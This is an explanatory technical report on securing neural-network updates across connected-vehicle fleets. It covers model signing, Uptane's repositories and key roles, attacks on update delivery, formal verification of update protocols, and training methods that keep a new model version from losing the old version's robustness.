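# Security guarantees for neural networks updated, shared or partly executed across fleets of connected vehicles

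## Neural networks in a vehicle fleet and the guarantees at stake

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, numbers that a training process adjusts until the program gives good answers on example data. Car makers use such networks to recognise objects, predict what other road users will do and choose a path. A maker or an outside tester can examine a network and establish, for example, that its file is genuine or that a faint disturbance in a camera image cannot stop it from detecting a pedestrian. Each finding applies to one set of weights, on one computer, at one time, and in a connected car all of these can change. The maker may replace the network over a wireless link, other vehicles may contribute data to it, and another machine may do part of the computing. The practical problem is to work out which findings still hold after such changes, and how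 to check this.

### What the networks do

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system that drives its driverless taxis. An encoder combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time into a list of objects and into embeddings (strings of numbers that later parts of the network use). A slower model that combines vision and language handles rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire on an otherwise clear road. A decoder takes both outputs, predicts how other road users will move and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That layer is a useful backstop, but it is also AI-based, so replacing it raises the same questions as replacing the driving network.

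Cars differ in how many networks they carry. A full build of Tesla's Autopilot involved 48 networks and took 70,000 GPU-hours to train, according to a 2022 Tesla web page cited in *Deep Learning model integrity checking mechanism using watermarking technique* (Hoque, Riya and Sun, 2023). Waymo has moved towards fewer, larger models. Fewer models should be easier to track, but a fault in one probably affects more of the car's functions.

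Some neural networks in vehicles detect cyberattacks. A car contains many electronic control units (ECUs), computers that run parts such as the brakes, doors and cameras, and they exchange messages with one another and with the outside world. An intrusion detector flags messages that do not fit the normal pattern. *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional detectors, which rely on static analysis, may miss attacks that change form, and this is one reason to use a learned model. A degraded intrusion detector is hard to notice because the car drives as before and the only symptom is the absence of alarms.

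### One model from training to use

Developers first train an object detector in a data centre. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to make real-time decisions on a vehicle, and then distils them by training smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. Engineers must then compile a student model's weights before they can run efficiently on the car's chip.

NVIDIA's June 2026 developer guide for TensorRT, its compiler and runtime for neural networks, describes how to prepare a trained model for automotive computers. The engineer exports the model to ONNX, a common exchange format. A builder then times the available implementations of each layer on the target graphics processor, keeps the fastest and outputs a binary file called an engine. The maker packages the engine, signs it and sends it out, and the car checks and stores the package. When the software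 starts, the runtime loads the engine, copies the weights into the processor's memory and applies the network to each new camera frame.

Engineers use "the model" to refer to at least four forms of the network: the trained weights, the exchange file, the engine and the copy in memory. Tests on the trained weights are evidence about the car only if every conversion preserved the network's behaviour. The conversions are not exact. According to NVIDIA, the builder's timings are noisy, so two builds of the same model can use different implementations, which add numbers in a different order and give slightly different outputs. NVIDIA describes the effect on the final result as usually very small. Once built, an engine gives the same output for the same input in the same environment, with a few documented exceptions.

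An update can also replace the compiler. Tesla's August 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), list an upgraded vision encoder as well as an AI compiler and runtime that Tesla rewrote from scratch. With the new compiler and runtime, a car would have needed new tests even if its weights had stayed the same.

### Replacing, sharing and splitting

Over-the-air (OTA) replacement of models is already in large-scale production use. A list of Tesla software changes hosted by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, records the OTA release in February 2025 of a new occupancy network, which estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled. OTA updates in general also reach many vehicles. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a research proposal for securing vehicle updates, reports that 5.1 million Teslas received OTA bug fixes in the last quarter of 2024. Nedelea's *Tesla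 FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that version 15 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, was reaching early-access users in November 2026.

Cars that receive these updates may run different networks under the same product name, as Tesla's do with FSD. Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars* describes a 2026 release for Hardware 3, an older onboard computer with about an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. Tesla distilled the newer computer's driving behaviour into a model that the older one could run, and sent it to early-access drivers first. Electrek puts the number of cars with the older computer at roughly 4 million, while Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) gives an estimate of 3.5 million, or 40% of all Teslas on the road.

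Sharing between vehicles takes two forms, both still mainly at the research stage. In federated learning, each car trains on its own data and sends only the model changes to a server, which combines them. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes this for intrusion detectors. In its design, sensor data, location history and message logs stay in the car, the cloud combines the changes, and every car receives the new weights in a signed package. In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data or features (a network's intermediate results) while driving, so one car can detect a cyclist whom only another car's sensors can pick up.

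Production fleets do learn from their cars, but in a more centralised way than federated learning. Waymo collects driving data, retrains its models itself, tests them in simulation and releases them after a safety review. Nedelea reports that, according to Tesla, version 15's navigation learns from the routes other Teslas take. A compromised car could at worst contribute bad data to Waymo's training, whereas under federated learning it contributes directly to the weights.

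Split inference, in which one machine computes the first layers of a network and another computes the rest, is also mainly a research subject. It could let a car with a weak computer use a strong model, but the answer would then depend on a radio link and on a machine the car cannot inspect. Waymo instead shrinks its models until they fit on board. *AdaptAV* (2026), a research system for an autonomous shuttle, uses a large cloud model to supervise the retraining of the shuttle's small detector but keeps live detection on the vehicle. It also ran the old and new detectors side by side on one onboard computer to smooth the changeover, and average processing time per frame rose only from 4.7 to 5.03 milliseconds.

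### The basic tools and two properties of models

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. If a single weight in a detector's file changes, the string changes too, so a car can check a download by comparing its hash with the one the maker published. However, if a model keeps training after delivery, every legitimate change breaks the match. Hoque and colleagues tried a looser check, teaching a model preset answers to secret random inputs so that the answers would survive further training. The check separated models poorly. A model without the secret training still scored 84% with a key length of 10 and 66% with a key length of 50. The tests used water-quality data, so they are at best a rough guide to how the check would perform on a driving model.

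A digital signature ties a hash to a person or company. The maker computes the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and each car verifies it with the matching public key. A valid signature on a new pedestrian detector means that someone with the maker's private key approved exactly this file. It does not show how well the detector finds pedestrians.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer where hardware prevents the rest of the system from reading or changing code and data. A roadside server could process a car's camera features inside a TEE to protect them from other software on the server. Cloud companies already rent out confidential virtual machines, which *AdaptAV* mentions as a way to protect vehicle images during processing.

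In remote attestation, a device sends another party a signed report to prove what software or data it holds. To check whether a car runs the new detector, the maker sends it a fresh random number. Protected hardware in the car signs that number together with a hash of the loaded software. The random number prevents the car from replaying an old report.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition an attacker has chosen. For example, a detector might recognise stop signs reliably, except those with a small yellow square in one corner. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss this, because the test images don't contain the square.

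Certified robustness is a proof that no input change within a stated limit alters the model's answer. For a model $f$, an image $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the usual form is

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, then no adjustment of up to two steps per pixel can turn "stop sign" into something else for that image. The proof has narrow terms. The yellow square changes a few pixels by a great deal and so falls outside the limit. And new weights make a new $f$, for which nobody has proved anything yet.

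### An invented fleet and six guarantees

Later examples use an invented fleet of 10,000 cars from one maker. Of these, 4,000 have an older onboard computer and 6,000 have a newer one, about the proportion that Axios gives for Tesla. All the cars use the same object detector, which the maker compiles separately for each type of computer. Version 1 is in service and version 2 is ready for release. A roadside server at one busy junction can compute the detector's later layers for passing cars and merge features from several of them.

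Six separate guarantees are at stake in this fleet. For each one, the right-hand column of the table gives a case where it holds but another fails.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Holds while another fails |
|---|---|---|
| File integrity | The installed model file is exactly the one its maker approved. | The maker signs version 2 without noticing a backdoor that makes it miss marked stop signs. Version 1 passed a test with such signs, so preserved behaviour fails. |
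| Preserved behaviour | A new model version keeps the tested protections of the version it replaces. | Version 2 passes every test in the data centre. Compiled with coarser arithmetic for the older computer, it misses distant pedestrians: deployment equivalence fails on 4,000 cars. |
| Deployment equivalence | The program running on the car's hardware behaves like the model that the maker tested. | The compiled detector matches the tested one at start-up. An hour later malware overwrites some weights in memory, and runtime integrity fails. |
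| Runtime integrity | The weights and code in memory remain unaltered while the model is in use. | The car's memory is intact, but the roadside server quietly substitutes a cheaper model for its share of the layers: execution integrity fails. |
| Execution integrity | A result received from another machine comes from the agreed model and the agreed input. | The server runs the right model on exactly the features it received. One car had invented an obstacle in its features, so input truthfulness fails. |
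| Input truthfulness | Data received from another vehicle reflects what its sensors really measured. | Every car reports honestly, but one owner has installed an unofficial detector: file integrity fails. |

The guarantees are distinct, but the checks for them often depend on one another. For example, comparing a compiled detector with the tested one is of little use if the car later installs a different file.

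The six guarantees do not fully cover backdoors. Preserved behaviour covers only protections that someone tested in the old version. If version 1 already contained the same backdoor, or if no test included the trigger, all six guarantees could hold on all 10,000 cars and the backdoor would still be there. The guarantees extend trust in an examined model to the running one, but they cannot make up for an inadequate first examination.

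An approved model's safe operation can depend on the computer that runs it, as Tesla's Hardware 3 release shows. OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, records that many owners reported severe overheating and failures of the Autopilot computer after the update, and that some needed new hardware. The summary attributes the problems to a model too demanding for the older computer. Owners' reports are weaker evidence than an engineering investigation. If the explanation is right, an authentic update from the manufacturer disabled the computer it ran on. Comparing outputs alone might not have caught the problem, since they could have been correct until the computer failed.

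### The attackers to consider

None of the failures at Tesla required an attacker, but regulators expect manufacturers to plan for attacks. The United Nations has introduced regulations on vehicle cybersecurity (R155) and software updates (R156), and *zk-ScalHard* matches them to the industry standards ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 24089. Aledhari and colleagues write that no specific regulations mandate cybersecurity for connected autonomous vehicles, which seems to conflict with R155 in the countries that apply it.

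Someone who steals the maker's signing keys can produce a file that every car accepts as the maker's own. The signature check then passes on all 10,000 cars, but file integrity has failed because the maker never approved the file. The guarantee is therefore separate from the check meant to establish it. The survey *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) calls over-the-air updates the most critical cybersecurity challenge for software-defined vehicles, because one compromised update can endanger millions of them at once.

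A corrupt supplier acts before the update is signed. The survey lists car makers, their suppliers, telecom operators and cloud providers among the parties to an update, and each may have its own security protocols. A supplier of training data, weights or compiler software could plant a backdoor, and the car maker would then approve and sign the result in good faith. Secure delivery does not prevent this, and Uptane, a widely discussed framework for vehicle updates, explicitly leaves malware inside a trusted package out of scope.

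Malware on one car can alter weights after the car has checked them, or falsify the car's reports about itself unless protected hardware signs those reports. It directly affects only that car, but when thousands of cars run identical software, a flaw that lets an attacker into one probably exists in the rest. The attacker also does not need to be near the car. Aledhari and colleagues cite an industry report in which at least 80% of attacks on connected cars were remote.

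A dishonest vehicle sends false data to others, whether its owner or an intruder is responsible. It may hold valid credentials. If it reports a lorry in the left lane, its signature identifies the sender but does not prove that the lorry was there. The vehicle can also send harmful training updates, which is known as poisoning. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* concludes that plain averaging of updates is insufficient because several compromised cars could act together.

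A compromised remote server can run the wrong model, return an old answer or tamper with a correct one. At the invented junction, this would affect each passing car for as long as the car relied on the server. A compromised server that combines training updates is more dangerous, because its output becomes the next version of the detector, which the maker may then sign and send to the whole fleet.

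## Signing a model and delivering it to every vehicle

On its way to 10,000 cars, a detection model passes through build servers, storage, a mobile network and each car's internal wiring, and someone could alter it at any of these points. Two kinds of signature protect it. One covers the model's files, so any machine can check that it has exactly what the maker approved. The other covers the delivery instructions, so each car can check that it is getting the right version at the right time.

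### Signing the model's files

A model usually consists of several files. For the invented fleet's detector these might be the compiled engine, a list of object classes and a configuration file that sets how to scale camera pixels. Someone who changes only the configuration file can ruin the answers even though the weights are genuine. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends one signature over the whole collection:

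1. The maker runs a hash function over every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, written in a fixed form so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key and stores the signature separately from the model files.
4. Before loading the model, the car verifies the signature, recomputes the hash of each file on its own disk and compares it with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the model invalid.

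OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, follows these steps. It works with a company's conventional long-lived keys or with certificates that expire soon after use. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. These signatures protect a model on its way from NVIDIA to a developer, and the developer's company has to protect it from there to the car.

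CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise swap it before publication. It advises users to verify the model when it arrives and ideally again just before loading it into memory, since the file could change on disk in between. Once the weights are in memory, they need separate checks.

Every conversion also creates a new file that needs its own signature. The hypothetical carmaker would sign the trained weights, the engine for the older computer and the engine for the newer one. Two builds of the same network can differ slightly, so the carmaker has to sign the exact build it tested.

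### How one changed weight changes the root

For very large models, the maker can hash blocks of a file separately and then combine the hashes in pairs until one is left. This structure is a hash tree, and the last hash is its root. A toy example shows how it works. Suppose a tiny detector has eight whole-number weights in four blocks of two, and let the hash of two numbers be

$$h(a,b) = (31a + 17b) \bmod 101,$$

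which is the remainder after division by 101. The right-hand column shows what happens when someone changes one weight in block 3 from 19 to 20.

| Part of the tree | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (weights 12 and 40) | 42 | 42 |
| Block 2 (weights 7 and 33) | 71 | 71 |
| Block 3 (weights 25 and 19) | 88 | 4 |
| Block 4 (weights 9 and 51) | 35 | 35 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 combined, from 42 and 71 | 85 | 85 |
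| Blocks 3 and 4 combined | 91 | 12 |
| Root | 41 | 11 |

The maker signs only the root, 41. A car with the altered weight computes 11 and rejects the model. The toy function is not secure, because anyone could quickly find other weights that also give 41. For a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

A tree also lets a car check one block without reading the rest. To check block 3, the car needs that block's weights, the hash of block 4 (35) and the combined hash of blocks 1 and 2 (85). For a model with 1,024 blocks, it would need ten such hashes. The manifest CoSAI describes is a flatter version, a list of file hashes with an optional root hash over the list. The maker can hash files in parallel, and a user can check only the files they need.

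### Uptane's two repositories

An attacker who cannot forge a signature could still resend version 1 of the detector, correctly signed, months after version 2 fixed a dangerous fault. The Uptane standard is designed for this kind of problem. It calls the file that an ECU installs an "image". An image can contain data without any code, so a maker could send new weights without new code.

The Image repository is the maker's catalogue of released software. It holds the files and signed metadata (data that describes them), and every car receives the same metadata. People run the repository and sign the metadata with offline keys, which they keep out of the server's reach, such as on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. According to Uptane's deployment guidance, they are expected to update the repository perhaps every two weeks or every month.

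The Director repository is an automated service that selects what each car should install. For every request, it looks up the car in an inventory database and signs new instructions. Its signing keys must therefore stay online, where an intruder who takes over the server can use them.

Each repository divides its signing work among four roles:

| Role | What its signed file contains | Key at the Director | Key at the Image repository |
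|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline | Offline |
| Targets | The name, length and hashes of each software file, and usually a release counter and the compatible hardware. The Director adds which ECU should install the file. | Online | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current Targets files | Online | Online or offline |
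| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest Snapshot file | Online | Online or offline |

Each of these metadata files also has its own version number and expiry date. The guidance suggests that the Director's Targets, Snapshot and Timestamp files expire after about a day and its Root file after about a year. It also suggests requiring several people to sign the most sensitive files, for example five of eight administrators for Root and three of four keys for the Image repository's Targets file. More keys would not help the Director's online roles, because an intruder on the server could use all of them.

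The Image repository can delegate part of the Targets role to a supplier. If another company made the fleet's detector, that company could sign its own models. The delegation would cover only the files listed in it and, if the vehicle maker wishes, only certain hardware.

### One update, from report to installation

In each car, a Primary ECU communicates with the repositories and passes updates to Secondary ECUs. If the computer running the detector is a Secondary, version 2 reaches it as follows.

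1. Each ECU signs a version report. It contains the ECU's identifier, the name, length and hashes of the installed file, the latest time that the ECU could verify, any attack it detected, and a number that changes every time so that nobody can reuse an old report. The Primary combines the reports into a vehicle version manifest, signs that and sends it to the Director.
2. The Director compares the manifest with its inventory, works out which updates fit together and signs its instructions, for example that this computer should install the version 2 engine for newer hardware.
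3. The Primary gets the time from a secure source and performs full verification. It checks the Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets files from the Director and then from the Image repository, and confirms that both Targets files give the same length and hashes for the engine.
4. The Primary downloads the engine, checks its hashes and passes it on with the metadata. The driving computer repeats the verification and installs the engine.
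5. The driving computer signs a new version report.

Some ECUs are too weak for full verification, so Uptane allows Secondaries to perform partial verification, in which they check only the time and the Director's Targets file. Anyone who holds the Director's Targets key and can send messages on the car's internal network can make such an ECU install malicious software. A computer that runs an object detector should have enough power for full verification, so its maker has little reason to use partial verification. A small ECU that runs a compact intrusion detector is probably more vulnerable.

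The version reports give the maker a limited view of the fleet. They record what each ECU installed, but according to Uptane's guidance, an attacker who controls an ECU's key can use it to send fraudulent reports.

### Four attacks on delivery

In a **rollback** attack, the attacker makes a car install an older approved version, typically one with a known flaw. An ECU rejects metadata whose version number is lower than that of the metadata it already has, which defeats simple replay. It also rejects a file whose release counter is lower than the installed file's. The counter matters when someone has stolen the Director's keys and can sign new instructions to install an old file. If the ECU does full verification, the thief would also need the Image repository's offline keys to change the counter in that repository's metadata.

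Under the current Uptane standard, version 2.1.0, ECUs compare version numbers when they verify metadata and compare release counters before they install a file. The survey *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) repeated a claim from two earlier works that Uptane is vulnerable to rollback because the car does not verify updates properly during installation. That doesn't fit the current standard, but a narrower form of the claim is still true. The standard recommends release counters but doesn't strictly require them, and an ECU accepts a file whose counter equals the installed one's. Uptane's guidance warns that if a maker never raises the counters, an attacker who has stolen the Director's keys can install obsolete versions.

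Counters also make it harder for the maker to roll back a model. To return to version 1 in an emergency, staff with offline keys would have to sign the old file again with a higher counter.

In a **freeze attack**, the attacker keeps sending a car old but properly signed metadata, so the car finds no new updates. Expiry dates limit this. If the Director's metadata expires after a day, a replayed copy stops working then, provided the car has the correct time. The guidance advises against using civilian GPS as the time source because attackers can fake its signals. A thief with the Director's online keys could keep signing fresh metadata that lists no updates for as long as the keys remain valid.

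A frozen car can be hard for its maker to recognise remotely. *ScalOTA* (Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo, 2023) estimates that an update of more than a gigabyte may take a week over a mobile network, partly because a car may be in use for only an hour a day. If a car still reports version 1 after three days, the maker cannot tell from that alone whether the car is under attack or the download is just slow.

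In a mix-and-match attack, an attacker makes a car install files that are each valid but do not work together, such as version 2 of the detector with a path planner that expects version 1's output. Normally the Director selects compatible files. The Snapshot file adds protection if someone steals a supplier's key, because it fixes which versions of the Targets files belong together. An attacker who steals the Director's keys can tell the car to install an incompatible set. The maker can prevent this by listing the dependencies in the Image repository's metadata and having ECUs check them, but by default, Uptane leaves this check to the Director.

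In a **partial installation** attack, the attacker lets some files of a compatible set through and blocks the rest. The attacker needs no stolen key, and signatures do not prevent the attack. Uptane does not guarantee that a car installs either the whole set or none of it. The version reports show the gap afterwards, and under the guidance, the Director should not send further updates that might conflict with what the car may still have installed. ECUs with enough storage can use a two-phase commit, in which each confirms that it is ready before any switches. For a single model, the maker can more simply put the weights and configuration in one file, so that one hash covers both.

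### What a thief can do with each key

The next table assumes that the maker follows Uptane's recommendations on counters, hardware identifiers and the storage of keys.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What still limits the thief |
|---|---|---|
| The Director's online keys | Install any software on ECUs with partial verification, given access to the car's internal network. On other ECUs, withhold updates or order incompatible sets. | ECUs with full verification reject files that the Image repository does not list, files for other hardware and older releases. |
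| The Image repository's Snapshot and Timestamp keys | Little on their own. With a supplier's key as well, publish a malicious file immediately. | The Director still has to select the file. |
| A supplier's key | Sign malicious files for that supplier's ECUs | The file still has to appear in the Image repository, and the Director has to select it. |
| The Image repository's Targets keys | Approve any file. With the Director's keys as well, install it on any ECU. | On its own, the thief needs the Director to list the same false file. |
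| A repository's Root keys | Replace all the other keys of that repository | ECUs with full verification still compare the two repositories. |
| The time source's key | Prolong a freeze, or make valid metadata look expired so that updates stop | ECUs do not accept a time earlier than that of their previous update. |
| An ECU's key | Send false version reports | The Director may notice an odd installation history. |

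Recovery is slow. The Root role can revoke the Director's online keys and issue new ones, but ECUs with partial verification have no fully secure way to receive the new keys over the air. The guidance recommends updating the cars manually after such a theft, for example at a dealership, partly so that staff can inspect them. The invented fleet could need 10,000 appointments for this.

### What formal analyses proved

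In formal verification, a tool searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated property. The usual attacker in such models can read, alter, drop and insert messages but cannot break the cryptography. A proof holds for the model and its assumptions, so it does not rule out mistakes in the software that a manufacturer writes.

*Formally Verifying the Security and Privacy of an Adopted Standard for Software-Update* (Boureanu, 2024) analysed Uptane 2.0 with a tool called Tamarin and found several flaws. Some proofs took more than 20 hours on servers with 400 gigabytes of memory, and others never finished.

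Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) used Tamarin and a second tool to study Uptane 2.1 in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. They concentrated on Secondaries with minimal partial verification and tested eight properties in nine scenarios, ranging from no attacker to one with stolen Root keys. They found five known attacks and six new ones.

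Their most reassuring proof shows that an attacker who controls all traffic inside and outside the car, but has no keys, cannot install its own software even on these weakly protected ECUs. The attacker can, however, freeze them by also dropping the messages that carry the current time. The standard did not clearly specify what an ECU should do when the time is missing, and two passages of the guidance seemed to contradict each other. The attacker can also leave a car with an incompatible mixture of files.

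Lorch and colleagues proved that an attacker outside the car who has no keys cannot carry out a rollback. When they also gave the attacker access to the car's internal network, the tool ran out of time, so that case remains open. An attacker with the Director's online keys can carry out a rollback on ECUs that use partial verification. Rollback is also possible without any stolen key if the maker omits two optional protections: raising the metadata's version number at each change and including version numbers for the software files.

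The analysis of Uptane found no attack in 20 combinations of property and attacker. The paper's text counts 14 of these as proved and 6 as unfinished, whereas its results table shows 17 and 3. The analysis modelled one Primary and two Secondaries, and assumed a trustworthy time source and no delegation to suppliers. The last assumption is a significant gap for a fleet whose suppliers sign their own models. The Uptane standards body accepted the findings. When the paper appeared, version 2.1 had addressed the replay of old vehicle manifests, and work on the freeze problem continued.

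The code in cars may be weaker than Uptane's design. Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, freely available implementation of Uptane. The implementation in Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that several large manufacturers use, left out parts of the metadata verification.

Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars studied a different framework, UniSUF, in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (November 2025). Using the tool ProVerif, they report that UniSUF keeps secrets confidential, accepts only authentic and unaltered software, prevents a return to a previously installed version and performs its steps in the right order. The abstract also lists liveness, meaning that every update process eventually ends, but the paper's discussion of earlier research makes clear that they argued for liveness from the design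 and did not prove it mechanically.

The UniSUF study assumes that each car starts with a trusted root certificate, that every participant can read a universal clock and that an attacker can delay a message only for a limited time. The freeze attack on Uptane depends on keeping an ECU from learning the current time, which these assumptions rule out. The two studies therefore don't show that UniSUF resists freezing better than Uptane.

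Hagen and colleagues also summarise research on Uptane implementations. In one bench test of the reference implementation, attacks such as freezing became feasible when specific defences, such as expiry checks, were missing. Another project ran an Uptane client inside a TEE on a Raspberry Pi computer and verified security properties of the client's code, assuming that the TEE and the server were trustworthy.

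Analyses of other frameworks are narrower. Shoker and colleagues designed ScalOTA, which delivers updates through charging stations, and gave proof sketches that it is safe and that updates eventually arrive. They assume that an attacker never controls both the server that directs updates and the one that stores them. Ponsard and Darquennes's *Towards Formal Security Verification of Over-the-Air Update Protocol* (2021) uses Tamarin to analyze UpKit, an update protocol for small connected devices. According to Hagen and colleagues, it mainly verifies that the firmware stays intact and that update requests are fresh.

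### Different models for different cars

A valid signature on a file does not show that other cars received the same file. Uptane's Director normally sends different instructions to different cars. The invented fleet, for example, needs a different engine for each of its two types of computer, and the maker may want to try version 2 on 100 cars first. But an insider could use the same mechanism to send a special detector to one politician's car. Every signature would pass the car's checks, and the owner would have nothing to compare the file with.

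Full verification makes this harder, because the special detector would have to appear in the Image repository's metadata, which is supposed to be the same for every car. Someone still has to check the metadata and notice the entry that doesn't belong. The guidance also describes a variant for customised files, where an ECU accepts a file signed only by the Director. A maker concerned about this risk should not deliver driving models that way.

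A transparency log can expose such a file. It is a public list that the operator can only add to, with entries that form the leaves of a hash tree. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes one for signed models. The training system obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the log stores the signature and certificate. The model comes with a proof of inclusion, the few hashes that link its entry to the log's root, as in the toy tree above. A user can check the proof long after the certificate has expired.

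For the invented fleet, the log should show exactly two engines for version 2. If cars refuse any engine without a proof of inclusion, an insider who wants to install a third has to log it, and anyone watching the log can ask the maker what it is for. The public would see a hash, not the weights, so the maker's design could stay secret. The log makes a rogue insider's release visible, but only if somebody is watching, and possibly after the car has installed the model. Sigstore presents the log as a way to stop an insider from releasing models in the company's name, which is less accurate. The log would not reveal which cars received the third engine or what the engine does differently.

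The log's operator could also show the targeted car one list and everyone else another. The two lists would have different roots, so cars and outside monitors could detect this by comparing the roots they had seen, but they need a channel that the operator does not control. Uptane's full verification does not include a check against a public log, so a carmaker would have to add one.

### What a signature leaves open

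These checks verify who approved a model and whether it arrived unchanged and on time, but they do not test how it behaves. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on its training and data. If a supplier had planted the yellow-square backdoor, the checks would still work as designed and all 10,000 cars would accept the detector.

A signer can attest to more than a model's hash. CoSAI distinguishes between claims of integrity (the model has not been altered), provenance (it came from a stated process and inputs) and properties (such as its score on a particular test). In 2023 the Uptane community accepted a proposal called Scudo, which adds signed records of the steps suppliers take to build software. Such records would help investigators trace a backdoor to the company or dataset it came from, and they make it harder for an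 outsider to insert a change unnoticed between steps.

Signed claims about a model depend on the honesty and skill of whoever signs them. A dishonest supplier can sign a false description of its training data, and an honest tester can sign a perfect score from a test that missed a backdoor. A signed score also applies only to the model file with the matching hash, so an updated model needs its own signed score.

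## Checking that a new version keeps the old version's protections

Version 2 of the invented fleet's detector can score higher than version 1 on every overall measure and still miss a cyclist that version 1 detected. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all the examples, so it can correct the detector's answers on ten images while making its answers on four others wrong. Nothing in the usual procedure prevents the answer on a particular image from changing.

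Adding categories makes a new version more likely to misclassify inputs that the old version got right. If version 2 learns to tell e-scooters from bicycles, each category gets less room, and a slight shift in a boundary can make it misclassify a bicycle that version 1 recognised confidently. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes this effect in image classifiers. Small updates can also cause these errors. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language-model updates, found more of them when the new model's average gain was smaller.

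### Counting what an update breaks

A negative flip is an input that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to attacks. In a robustness negative flip, an attacker who can alter an image only within a fixed limit can fool the new model but not the old one. Both models may still classify the unaltered image correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test could miss the loss of robustness.

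For $m$ test images $x_j$ with true labels $y_j$, the two rates are

$$\text{NF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x_j) = y_j \text{ and } \hat y^{\text{new}}(x_j) \ne y_j\right]$$

$$\text{RNF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x'_j) = y_j \text{ and } \hat y^{\text{new}}(x''_j) \ne y_j\right]$$

where $\hat y$ is a model's answer and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The altered image $x'_j$ is the result of an attack on the old model, and $x''_j$ the result of a separate attack on the new one. A tester who only replayed the images that had failed against version 1 would miss weak spots that are new in version 2.

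Suppose the maker attacks both versions on 10,000 test images:

| | Version 2 resists | Version 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 resists | 6,600 | 400 | 7,000 |
| Version 1 fails | 700 | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,300 | 2,700 | 10,000 |

Robustness rises from 70% to 73%, but 400 images have lost their protection, which is 4% of the total and 5.7% of those that version 1 protected. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that the change in an average is the positive flips minus the negative ones, here 7% minus 4%. The same three-point rise could come from gaining 300 images and losing none, or from gaining 3,000 and losing 2,700, so the maker has to compare the two versions image by image. Which images flip also matters. An attacker can look for a pattern, so 400 failures on stop signs in low sun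 are probably more dangerous than 400 scattered ones.

### Training against flips

Angioni and colleagues measured robustness negative flips between seven published image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks. They paired the models as old and new versions and tested each pair on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Even when the new model was more robust on average, the rate of negative flips ranged from roughly 2% to 6%.

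An earlier method, positive-congruent training (PCT), penalises a new model for departing from the old model's output on examples that the old model got right. It works on unaltered images. Robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), the method that Angioni and colleagues propose, applies a similar penalty to attacked images. For each training image, the attack looks for the altered version $x'$ that makes the following loss as large as possible, and training then adjusts the model $f$ to reduce it:

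$$\gamma\, L(y, f(x')) + \alpha\, L_D(f(x'), f^{\text{src}}(x')) + \beta\, \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x') = y\right] L_D(f(x'), f^{\text{old}}(x'))$$

- $L$ is the ordinary error against the true label $y$.
- $L_D$ is half the squared distance between two models' output scores. In the second term, it keeps $f$ close to $f^{\text{src}}$, the improved model from which training starts.
- The last term pulls $f$ towards the old model, but only where the old model answers the attacked image correctly.
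- The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1 and set the balance.

The main comparison covered ten updates in which the new model was better on both accuracy and robustness and the flip rate was at least 3%. It also included PCAT, a version of PCT that trains on attacked images. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, compared with installing the new model as is, and negative numbers are improvements.

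| Method | Error on ordinary images | Error under attack | Negative flips | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | −4.62 | +15.14 | −1.58 | +11.05 |
| PCAT | −2.59 | +4.38 | −1.12 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | +0.29 | −1.00 | −0.18 |

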